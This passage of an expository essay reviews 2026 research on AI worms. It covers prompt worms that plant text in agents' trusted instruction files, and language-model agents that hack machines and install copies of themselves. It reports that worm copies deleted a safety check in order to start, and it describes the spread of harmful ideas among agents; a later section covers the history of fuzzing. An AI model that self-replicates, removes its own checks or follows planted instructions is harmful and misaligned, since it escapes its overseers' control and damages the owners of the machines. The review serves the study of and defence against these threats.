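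| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 53% |

Repetition helped every time, but less than it would have if failures had been random. Each row averages over nine combinations of route and payload, some of which almost always worked while others rarely did. GLM-5, for example, accepted 90% of the attacks that used add-on packages and only 39% of the rest. More attempts help when a target accepts an attack some of the time, but add little when the target consistently refuses.

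The worm's text did not need to include a reply for hesitant targets, because the infected agent's own model wrote one to suit the conversation. The host therefore supplied knowledge during the spread that the worm did not contain. The researchers still had to know that OpenClaw loads certain files at every start and that its agents treat those files as authoritative.

To see how much an attack depends on knowledge of its target, the researchers tested theirs on Hermes Agent, a program that other developers had written separately. The original method failed because Hermes loads the full text of an add-on only when an agent asks for it, and because a security scanner blocked the original payloads every time. After the researchers redesigned the attack around these differences, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the comparable attack on OpenClaw with the same model. Even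 though a language model can make sense of a new message, the attacker still has to be right about which files the harness will load.

One OpenClaw setting also stopped the worm completely. The setting confines the agent's actions to a temporary, isolated environment, so changes to the instruction files disappear when the session ends. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on public websites, and none had this setting switched on.

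Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, automated the search for such weaknesses. Their tool reads an agent program's source code and traces which stored files reach the language model. It found 31 suitable files in three programs, and the resulting worm made three hops between different programs without adaptation. The tool extracts platform-specific knowledge from the source code before the worm is released, so Zha and Wang's claim that it requires no such knowledge is true only of the person using it.

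### How much the host matters

A change in the host can stop a prompt worm that depends on the host to interpret it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied texts that give an agent a belief or aim and the urge to spread it. They put one infected agent into a team of six that shared a programming project. A text promoting the supremacy of AI over humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. A text about whale welfare spread much more widely. A brief warning about such ideas in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune.

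Warnings worked much less well in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The strictest set prohibited agents from ever changing their own instruction files at the request of outsiders, and it reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%. The two results are compatible because a speech about machine liberation is easy to recognise from a description, while AgentWorm's text resembles routine set-up advice. Once an agent has stored that text, it is in the same trusted file as the warning, and the agents often followed whichever was more specific.

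### Uniform targets or more attempts

An attack with little information about its targets can still spread if the targets are alike or the attack can make many attempts. If each copy of a worm tries n random machines before someone removes it, and its exploit works on a share f of them, the reproduction number R is initially nf, so the worm needs more than 1/f attempts per copy to spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues apply the same rule to prompt worms, which need more than 1/p contacts if each contact passes on the infection with probability p.

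If 900 machines in a network of 1,000 run the same flawed program, a worm with a single fixed exploit for that program can infect at most 90% of the network. If the machines are instead split evenly among ten programs, and the exploit works on only one of those programs, the worm can infect at most 10%.

If each copy makes eight attempts, R is 7.2 in the uniform network and 0.8 in the varied one, where the worm dies out. Doubling the number of attempts raises R to 1.6 in the varied network. Adding a second exploit, for another of the ten programs, would have the same effect on R if each attempt tried both. The second exploit would also increase the number of machines the worm can infect from 100 to 200, whereas extra attempts can't take a fixed exploit beyond the machines that have its flaw.

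Knowing where the vulnerable machines are has the same effect as making more attempts. Suppose each department in the varied network runs a different program, and the worm, like Code Red II, sends half its probes to its neighbours. Then 55% of its probes reach machines with the flaw, so R is 4.4 with the original eight attempts. The worm will probably infect its whole department, but it still cannot infect any other.

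A network that looks varied may also be uniform in some way that an attacker can use. The ten programs might all contain the same flawed component. The Morris worm's password guessing didn't need a flaw in any program, because people chose easily guessed passwords whatever computers they used. Prompt worms similarly depend on the tendency of language models to follow instructions in what they read, though this tendency varied widely between models in these experiments.

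An AI worm can in principle use exploits that its author did not prepare, but it then needs information about each machine and a model that can act on that information.

### The knowledge in an exploit

One could object that even the simplest fixed worm contains a great deal of knowledge about its target, compressed into its exploit. Code Red's request had to be longer than the space that Microsoft's web server set aside for it, and had to put the right instructions in the right place. An expert could work out a good deal about the server from the request alone. On this view, it is misleading to say that Code Red spread without understanding.

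The objection is correct about the attack as a whole, since the worm could not have spread if somebody had not studied that server closely. But a worm can contain information without being able to use it in a new situation. A locksmith can infer a lock's shape from its key, but the key cannot adjust itself to fit a different lock. Code Red II kept sending its request to Windows NT servers that it could only crash, whereas someone who understood the flaw might have changed the request.

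A worm's maker can rely on other people's knowledge of the target, as WannaCry's makers did when they used an exploit that others had written. An exploit may not even require anyone to understand the target first. Papadopoulos and colleagues produced their texts by a form of artificial selection, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the candidates and received scores for how well each one spread. In one series of experiments, the agents' paraphrasing tended to degrade the message, so selection favoured texts containing instructions for each agent to copy them word for word. The researchers compare this solution to a program that prints its own code.

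The search drew on the rewriting model, which had already learned a lot about language and persuasion. But much of what made the texts effective came from the trials and was specific to their conditions. Texts that had evolved where the first agent could contact all the others often failed when they had to pass through an intermediary. An exploit found by trial and error alone would likewise fit its target closely, although nobody would have worked out why.

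## Experiments with worms driven by language models

A fixed worm carries a prewritten attack, but an AI worm has to work out an attack for each machine. If it carries its own model, it must also get many gigabytes of weights running on an unfamiliar computer. Researchers first tested parts of this process separately. In May and June 2026, two groups reported experiments in which language models broke into computers and started copies that attacked others, though both groups had made their targets easy to attack.

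### Early tests of separate skills

*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divided replication into 201 tasks in four areas: obtaining computing resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. The models tested did well at obtaining resources, for instance by navigating the websites of companies that rent out computers. They did worse at setting up copies and keeping access. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that published the tests, did not claim that a model that passed every task could replicate from start to finish.

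A worm has to complete all the steps in a row, which is much harder than completing each one sometimes. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. But a model that succeeds in only 7% of single tries also has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. With one try at each of four such steps, it would complete all four about once in 40,000 attempts.

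In another early experiment, Air and colleagues gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B direct access to a second machine, so it did not have to break in. They report that it copied itself there in 70% of attempts.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the two parts of self-replication together. They defined these as hacking, which means getting control of another machine, and copying, which means moving the weights, harness and instructions there and getting the model to run. In each run, an agent on one computer attacked a second computer hosting a website with one planted flaw. The prompt identified the target and contained an instruction to break in and install a working copy.

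The researchers tracked eight milestones. The four for hacking were finding the web application, obtaining a username and password, logging in, and gaining full control of the machine. The four for copying were locating the weights, transferring them, starting the software that runs the model, and getting an answer from the new copy. A run that reached the last milestone counted as a success, whether or not the copy went on to attack anything.

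| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
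| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The Qwen models are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number before the first "B" gives their size in billions of weights. Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their success rates because they wanted to measure what the models could do. Refusals were also an unreliable obstacle, since Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time with this target, never with a second one, and 78% of the time with later ones. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also retrain it not to refuse.

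The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights are on their developers' servers, where the agents could not reach them. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which it installed Qwen, not a rate of self-replication. Any further spread would depend on Qwen, which succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts.

Copying was harder than hacking for most of the models. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but transferred the weights in only eight and produced two working copies. Opus 4.5 also gained control in every run that it did not refuse, and produced six working copies. Even Opus 4, the oldest of these models, could already break into a target this easy. The share of runs that produced a working copy therefore rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months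 later, because the models got better at installing software. Among the open-weight models, many late failures occurred when a transfer timed out or the agent ran out of room for text.

There were too few runs for a precise comparison. Nine successes in 47 attempts are compatible with a true rate from 10% to 33%, and 16 in 48 with a rate from 22% to 47%. The two models also used different harnesses. Qwen3.6-27B may therefore not be better at this task than its much larger relative, though its smaller size did not prevent it from succeeding.

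Euronews (2026) reported a claim that this was the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. The claim is true only if self-replication is defined to include breaking into the other machine, because Qwen2.5-32B had already copied itself to a machine it had permission to use.

### A chain of three copies

Air and colleagues next tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single prompt. The prompt contained no exploit and no information about the later targets. Each of the other machines hosted a website with a different flaw. The agent broke into the American machine, transferred its weights and harness, and started a copy with the same prompt. That copy then attacked the Finnish machine in the same way. The third copy was running after 2 hours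 and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers then ended the experiment.

The copies did not have to search for victims, because the researchers had set up each machine so that the same name led to the next target. One successful chain is also not enough to estimate how often chains succeed. If each step worked 33% of the time, as in the earlier runs with this model, three steps in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

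In a larger series of runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the researchers saved the state of a machine after a successful replication and used it as the starting point for new attacks. The success rate fell from 19% for the original to 9% for its copies and 6% for copies of those copies. But the copies gained full control of their targets in 94% to 96% of runs without refusals, compared with 64% for the original, so they had not become worse at hacking. Each generation faced different websites and started from a machine that an agent had set up, and either difference could have affected the results.

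The chain also falls well short of an outbreak, which requires each copy to make more than one new copy on average. A copy that has one target and succeeds 33% of the time has a reproduction number of about a third. To cause an outbreak, it would need more than three suitable targets before someone removed it. In this experiment, a suitable target had to have a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs large models. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding such machines that are both reachable and easy enough to break into.

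### A worm on a mixed network

Guan and colleagues started their worm on one machine in an isolated network with 33 virtual machines it could attack. The worm had no information about the network's layout or the targets' operating systems and weaknesses. The targets represented servers, office computers and small connected devices, and ran various versions of Linux and Windows. Some had published software flaws. Others had weak or reused passwords, careless settings, or common programming mistakes in software the researchers had written, for which no ready-made exploit existed. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time, and did not intervene.

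| Stage | Average per run | Share of all 33 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% | 95% |
| Machine taken over, with administrator's powers | 23.1 | 70% | 74% |
| Copy of the worm running | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of the network's 33 machines is 70.0%. Their figure matches 23.1 out of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified. Their 61.8% for replication is a share of the whole network, so the two percentages have different denominators.

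Single attempts were much less reliable than these totals suggest. The worm identified the weakness in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of its attempts to exploit one succeeded. In two-thirds of the failed exploitations, the model had chosen a suitable method but written faulty code or commands. In another quarter, it had recognised the type of flaw but had not located it on the machine. When the model failed to identify a weakness, it had usually invented one or concentrated on harmless standard services.

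Repeated attempts made up for some of this. If one copy failed to take over a machine, another could try later, possibly with a different approach. The success rates imply that the worm made only about two attempts per machine in a week, so it might have taken over more of the network with more time. But growth slowed towards the end as the easier targets ran out.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, because the model had to produce hundreds of responses for each target. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, by about three a day, although an infection should speed up as new copies start spreading it. Limited computing power may partly explain this. All 15 runs shared 30 GPUs, which could handle about ten requests at a time for each run. Once more than ten copies were working, they would have competed for the model much as copies of Slammer competed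 for bandwidth.

### Running the model on captured machines

Guan and colleagues designed the worm to use the computing power of the machines it infects. When it takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it is supposed to install its language model there. Copies on other machines send their requests to the machines running the model. Most copies therefore need only the harness, so even a small device can be used to launch further attacks.

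The main experiments did not test this arrangement in full. Five of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs, but the researchers did not have enough to equip them in every run, so the copies passed their requests back through their parents to the first machine, which sent them to shared GPUs. In a separate test with real GPUs in the five machines, the researchers gave the worm administrator passwords so it did not have to break in. The worm installed the model and started a copy that used it in 22 of 32 attempts. When the copy could use a model elsewhere, 30 of 32 attempts succeeded.

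So no run showed this worm breaking into a machine, installing its model there and using that model to continue the attack. Air and colleagues' chain did all of this three times, but against simple targets that the researchers had chosen. Each study demonstrated much of what the other did not, but a worm that combined their abilities would be subject to both sets of failures.

The two experiments also differ in which step was harder, because Guan and colleagues had done most of the copying work in advance. Most of Air and colleagues' agents took over the target easily but then failed to install a copy. Guan and colleagues' worm had more trouble with the attack, but it installed a copy on 88% of the machines it took over. Air and colleagues left the installation to the agent, which had to move an entire model. Guan and colleagues had found that their model made too many mistakes when it did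 this work unaided, so they wrote tools for the routine parts and left the model to deal with unexpected problems.

### Copies that changed their own code

Guan and colleagues did not instruct the worm to modify itself, but it did. They had included a check to prevent anyone from accidentally starting the program outside the test network. The check wrongly shut down new copies on two operating systems. Several times, the parent copy examined the error message, deleted the check from the new copy's files and successfully started that copy. The barriers that contained the worm were outside the virtual machines, where it could not change them.

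These edits are variation that ordinary worms lack. A parent produced a modified copy that could run where an unmodified one could not, and if that copy later sent its own files to another machine, its descendants would have inherited the change. But the worm averaged only about five generations per run, which left very little time for selection between versions.

In another run, the researchers accidentally packed a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The copies shared the passwords and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy except one they had overlooked, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. They excluded this run from their results.

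### Whether small models lack information or reasoning

Earlier evaluations had found small open-weight models too weak to pose much of a threat of this kind. Guan and colleagues argue that these models reason well enough but lack information. A small model may correctly identify the type of flaw in a website but not recall the exact input that exploits it. Their harness therefore looked up relevant guidance and published vulnerabilities and added them to the model's input. It also kept records of the information the worm had gathered about each machine.

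Three of the machines had vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training, so the model could not have learned about them in training. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of these vulnerabilities, both in Linux, it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts using a single document of publicly available instructions. The model must therefore have been able to use new information, but it did not discover the flaws, and somebody had already published how to exploit them.

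The run with the accidental passwords is also consistent with the argument. It used the same model as the other runs, but the worm spread much faster because it had better information.

Besides supplying information, the harness divided the attack into phases and let the model begin each one only after checking that it had completed the last. It also made the model abandon an approach after repeated failures, because otherwise the model continued with methods that could not work. Ordinary code therefore did much of the work of recognising failed plans, which is part of reasoning. A lack of facts also does not fully explain faulty code, the most common cause of failed exploitations. Running the same model against the same machines twice, once without the reference material and once without the rules that controlled its decisions, could separate the effects of missing information from those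 of weak reasoning.

The danger of such a worm depends little on whether its success comes from the model or the harness, since each copy has access to both. The distinction matters more for evaluations, because a small model that fails with a simple harness might succeed with a better one written later.

### Replication on cheap home devices

Both worms depended on powerful GPUs. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported experiments for Anthropic on whether a worm could instead use devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*).

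*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it slowly. Zhou and Freeman also found that an agent using a model with nine billion weights could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Someone writing a worm with fixed code would have to prepare for each type in advance.

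Another experiment tested the whole process on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers placed a worm on one and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. According to Nolan, it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

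GLM-5.2 itself is too large to run on such devices. Its 753 billion weights take up 1.51 terabytes, as Newkirk (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2*. The TV boxes have four gigabytes of memory each, so it would take nearly 380 of them just to hold the uncompressed model. No open-weight model in the test was both good enough to complete the process and small enough to fit on a modest group of these devices.

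The test was also easier than a real attack. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security steps. The target machines required no password, so the experiment tested finding machines and installing copies but hardly tested breaking in.

Small models failed here, although Qwen3.6-27B had made a chain of three copies in May. Air and colleagues gave that model one target at a time and ran it on the kind of server people normally write such software for. Even there, it failed in two-thirds of its attempts on the first target. A model can occasionally complete a familiar sequence of steps and still be too unreliable to spread across a group of unfamiliar devices.

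Small models became better at setting up a model when each copy left notes for the next. Their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This is evidence that an AI worm could pass on useful experience. It does not show natural selection, because the notes could improve by accumulating, without any line of copies displacing another.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

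Zhou and Freeman expect a worm of this kind to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become a million in about two months. Slammer would have needed about three minutes to do the same if it had kept up its early pace. The slower worm could still be hard to eradicate, since its copies would not depend on a central server and few people check their TV boxes for infections.

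The researchers also tracked how quickly small open-weight models had improved. If the trend continued, a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small replicators might become possible soon afterwards. The forecast concerns performance in Anthropic's simplified tests, so a model could match GLM-5.2 there and still be unable to break into a password-protected device or run fast enough on captured hardware to spread before the hardware's owners noticed.

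*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), published on 31 October, still described small self-replicating models as a prospect for the near future. By early December, with little time left for the forecast to come true, nobody appears to have reported a small model that completed the eight-machine test, or a worm of this kind on real home devices.

### Size, traffic and missing defenders

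Critics of these experiments have mostly accepted the results but questioned whether they would carry over to real networks. After Air and colleagues published their study, the cybersecurity expert Watkins objected in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention, and a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos would need too many resources to replicate itself.

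The later experiments partly answer the objection about size. Guan and colleagues' worm needed only one GPU for its model, and Zhou and Freeman showed that cheap devices working together could run a smaller one. Machines with suitable GPUs are also fairly common. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million datacentre GPUs in four years, most with at least 80 gigabytes of memory. But a worm can use only those it can reach and break into, and Air and colleagues concede that few servers exposed to the internet have them. The experiments provide no evidence that the largest models could spread in this way.

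Network traffic remains a problem for a worm that carries its model's weights. Even Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took up about 119 gigabytes in Air and colleagues' experiments. Some of their agents chose to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the attacking machine. Such a download looks normal at a company that works with AI models but stands out on a hospital's office computers. In Guan and colleagues' design, copies of the worm without a GPU send their requests elsewhere, which avoids most of the large transfers, but defenders could notice those requests too.

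The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and suggested that the results might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues' targets had no protective layers and kept their login details where an intruder could find them. Guan and colleagues gave every machine at least one exploitable weakness, let every machine reach every other and installed no software to detect or block attacks. They also deliberately left out features that would conceal their worm. Active defenders would almost certainly reduce the spread of the worm as tested, but a version with concealment features could do better or worse against them than the tested worm did without defenders.

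Real incidents offer only indirect evidence about such worms. Boudier (2026) reports in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and carried out tens of thousands of actions. The break-in shows that real defences do not always keep such attackers out. But the company detected the intrusion, largely with the help of AI, and a worm that defenders detect may not last long enough to make many copies of itself.

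Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, criticised Anthropic's tests in more detail. According to Nolan, he complained that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines had no passwords. The complaint about instructions does little to weaken a claim about capability, since a person who releases a worm can give it the same instructions. The other two complaints are stronger, because a worm has to get in and start its copies without the researchers' help. Air and colleagues' chain did both, as did Guan and colleagues' worm on a wider range of machines, but neither ran on cheap home devices.

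### What generating attacks adds to a worm

Guan and colleagues' network of 33 machines allows a rough comparison between the AI worm and a worm with a fixed set of exploits. One machine had the flaw that WannaCry used, so a worm with only that exploit could have infected only that machine. Ten others each had a different flaw from the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. A worm with exploits for all eleven flaws could have used them to enter at most eleven machines, and probably fewer, because two of the flaws help only an attacker who already has some access. The AI worm started copies of itself on an average of 20.4 machines.

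The comparison is somewhat unfair to fixed worms, which can also guess passwords or reuse stolen ones, as the 1988 worm did. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that existing attack software can try many exploits automatically. They argue that a fixed program would still have difficulty choosing among them, recovering from failures and combining clues, but they did not test this by running such a program on their network.

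The AI worm's clearest advantage was on machines for which nobody could have prepared a specific exploit. When Guan and colleagues gave each machine equal weight, the worm's attempts succeeded 52% of the time against published software flaws and 55% of the time against more general weaknesses, such as careless settings and programming mistakes in unfamiliar websites. To exploit the general weaknesses, the language model had to gather information about a machine, form a hypothesis about what was wrong with it and test it. This amounts to building a system model in the sense used earlier, though often a poor one, and the worm did so while spreading instead of relying on a system model that its maker had used beforehand.

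The advantage comes with a large loss of speed. At the 44% success rate in Guan and colleagues' experiments, a copy needs more than two attempts on average to replace itself. A fixed worm whose exploit worked on one machine in 33 would need about 33, but Slammer could send that many probes in about a hundredth of a second, while the AI worm needed days for a few attempts. On the internet of 2003, where tens of thousands of machines had the same flaw, generating a new attack for each one would only have slowed Slammer down.

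An AI worm can exploit flaws that its maker did not choose in advance. It can therefore keep spreading on a varied network after owners have patched the best-known flaws, as long as enough other weaknesses remain and nobody removes its copies first.

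## How trying many inputs finds flaws without knowledge of the system

A fuzzer runs a program on many inputs and checks for failures. It can find flaws that nobody suspected because it doesn't need a hypothesis about what is wrong or a prediction of what any input will do. Guan and colleagues' AI worm, by contrast, had to generate a hypothesis about what was wrong with each machine before it could break in.

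### Random characters and Unix programs

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace their work to a stormy night when one of them was connected from home to a computer at work by telephone line. Rain on the line added stray characters to what he typed. The researchers had not expected this noise to crash basic programs, though the noise itself did not surprise them.

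The researchers wrote a program called fuzz that produces random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard programs, including text editors, a mail program and compilers, on seven versions of the Unix operating system. The streams were 1,000 to 100,000 characters long, and some included unprintable characters. A second tool passed characters to interactive programs as if someone were typing them. The researchers counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, and did not check whether the others produced the right output.

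Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs failed on each of the six versions of Unix that were tested fully. The lowest failure rate, 12 of 49 programs, was on IBM's AIX, a commercial product that the company had already tested itself.

Many of the programs failed because they stored input in a fixed space without checking that it fitted. Two programs for connecting to other computers, ftp and telnet, crashed because they used the same unsafe input function that the 1988 worm had exploited by sending an overlong line of text. The researchers found this kind of mistake by trying random input, whereas Morris had found it by studying the system.

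One flaw in a command shell involved two features that seemed harmless separately. When the shell could not find an earlier command that the user had asked it to repeat, it put the user's text into an error message and passed the message to a printing function that treats percent signs as formatting instructions. A tester would have had to consider both features together to design a test for this flaw, but a random string happened to contain the right characters.

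The method continued to work on later systems. *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) found that Unix programs had become noticeably more reliable but still failed at significant rates. The researchers could not crash any of the network services they tested. Miller and Cooksey recall that in a 2000 study of Windows, random mouse and keyboard events crashed or hung at least 45% of programs.

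### The chance of success after many tries

Miller and colleagues compared their tests to a random walk through the states that a program can be in. The tester doesn't need to know how these states connect, because the program itself computes where each input leads. The tester still needs an oracle, which is a way to check whether an attempt has found a flaw. Crashes are convenient for this because the operating system detects them automatically.

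Blind search is then mainly a question of numbers. Suppose each random input has a chance p of triggering a flaw. The chance that n independent tries all miss is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a computer making 1,000 tries a second has about a 97% chance of succeeding within an hour. It reaches an even chance in under 12 minutes, while a person typing one input a minute without stopping would need more than a year to do the same. If the chance per try is one in a trillion, the computer would need about 32 years on average.

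The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier tries, which is not always true. A fuzzer that repeats inputs wastes tries, much as Code Red's first version wasted probes. Earlier tries can also change the system. If a website locks an account after three wrong passwords, the fourth guess cannot succeed.

More often, the problem is that nobody knows p, the chance that a single try triggers a flaw. Suppose half of all programs have a flaw that one input in 500,000 triggers, and the other half have none. The average chance per try is still one in a million, but an hour of tries on a randomly chosen program has about a 50% chance of finding a flaw, not the 97% it would have if every program had the average chance. More tries will hardly raise it. Repeated attempts helped AgentWorm less than expected for the same reason. So a long run without a crash may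 mean that the program has no flaws of the kind the oracle detects, or that this fuzzer is very unlikely to trigger them.

### Keeping inputs that reach new code

Random characters rarely get far into a program that checks its input. If a program rejects every file that does not start with the right four bytes, almost all random files test only that check. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) uses the term "blackbox" for fuzzing that ignores a program's internal structure, and "whitebox" for fuzzing that analyses it. Coverage-guided fuzzing, a "greybox" method, lies between them. It records which parts of the program each input causes to run, and works in a loop:

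1. The fuzzer starts with a pool of inputs, called seeds. One file is enough.
2. It picks an input from the pool and changes it at random, for example by altering a byte or by joining its first half to the second half of another input.
3. It runs the program on the result. Small pieces of code that the fuzzer's tools have added to the program record which branches it takes.
4. If the program crashes or takes too long, the fuzzer saves the input for someone to examine.
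5. If the input reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards the input.
6. The fuzzer returns to step 2.

*Smart Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) describes this loop in American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a widely used fuzzer written by the security researcher Michal Zalewski.

A four-byte password shows how much the feedback can help. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, possible passwords. If the program checks all four bytes at once, every wrong guess gives the same result. At 1,000 random guesses a second, finding the password takes about 50 days on average.

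If the program instead checks the bytes one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, a correct first byte makes it run new code. The fuzzer keeps that input and can build on it, so it can find the four bytes separately. If every change is to the byte being guessed, each byte takes an average of 256 tries and the whole password takes about 1,024, or one second.

A real fuzzer has no information about which byte to change. In the example from SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a set of university course notes, the fuzzer therefore picks the byte at random too, with a one in four chance of picking the right byte and a one in 256 chance of giving it the right value. The average for the whole password rises to 4,096 tries. If the fuzzer also chooses with equal probability among all the inputs in its pool, of which only the newest can lead to the next byte, the average is about 10,000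 tries, which still takes only ten seconds.

Coverage guidance does not help when a program gives no partial feedback. *Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) describes a test of AFL on a small function with five possible paths, one of which required a 32-bit number to equal 42. AFL missed that path in 12 hours, despite generating about 311 million inputs. If each input has one chance in 4.3 billion of success, the formula gives that many inputs only a 7% chance. A fuzzer that also measured how close each input came to meeting the condition explored all five paths in 0.27 seconds, with 372 inputs.

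### JPEG images from a text file

In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski gave AFL a single text file containing the word "hello" and had it test a program that opens JPEG images. The program rejected the file immediately. A blackbox fuzzer would have had practically no chance of turning the file into an image, because it would have had to get dozens of random changes right at the same time.

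Within about a millisecond, AFL changed the first byte to the one that begins every JPEG file. The program still rejected the file but took a slightly different path through its code, so AFL added the file to its pool. A change to the second byte soon completed the marker that identifies a JPEG. Over several hundred generations and several hundred million runs, AFL assembled the other structures that an image needs.

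The first valid image appeared after about six hours on a computer with eight processor cores. It was a blank grey strip, 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall. AFL then used it as a seed and quickly produced a variety of other images. Zalewski had not adapted AFL to images, and he reports similar results with programs that read other kinds of file.

Gutmann (2016) had a similar experience when he used AFL on his own encryption software. He started with a file of encryption keys in one format and later found AFL testing the code for a completely different format, PGP. AFL had turned his file into a correctly structured PGP file whose contents were meaningless.

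### The comparison with natural selection

AFL's pool of inputs meets the conditions for evolution: inputs differ, their descendants inherit most of their content, and only some inputs have descendants. This explains how a complicated file can develop without a designer. The process is closer to breeding than to natural selection, because the inputs do not copy themselves and the fuzzer's programmer set the rule for which ones it keeps.

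Unlike natural selection, the fuzzer also selects for novelty. In nature, a variant that reproduces faster can displace the rest. According to *Technical Details*, part of the documentation for AFL's successor, AFL++, new finds join the existing inputs without automatically replacing them, so the fuzzer can explore several incompatible features of a file format at once. The fuzzer does not add an input that merely repeats what another has achieved.

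The fuzzer keeps an exact copy of every input in the pool, so it can also make far more drastic changes than an organism could survive. Eigen's error threshold does not apply, because a bad mutation wastes one try and leaves the parent intact.

Finally, the fuzzer selects inputs that reach new code, although the tester wants inputs that cause failures. This works to the extent that fuzzers that reach more code also find more bugs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found a strong correlation between the two.

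### The record of OSS-Fuzz

Google has run a free fuzzing service for open-source software, OSS-Fuzz, since 2016. It covered 1,320 projects in August 2025, according to *Raise or Check?* (2026). By default, the service rebuilds each project once a day and fuzzes the new version, typically for about ten minutes. When it finds a bug, it files a report that stays private until the developers fix the bug or 90 days pass.

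OSS-Fuzz has helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026). The study also covers 61,444 bugs from 559 projects. A typical project had about one bug for every 50 builds, though some had far more. *From Finding to Fixing*, by Google's Kilian and Ingram (2026), describes the rate of false alarms as close to zero. That is plausible because the fuzzer has an actual input on which the program failed.

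Projects tend to have many bugs when they join a fuzzing service, so the early sessions find the most. But developers keep adding new code, and an earlier study that Shirai and colleagues cite found that recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs. Even well-tested software continues to yield flaws. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, a specialised fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities in six months, and a system based on a language model found 45.

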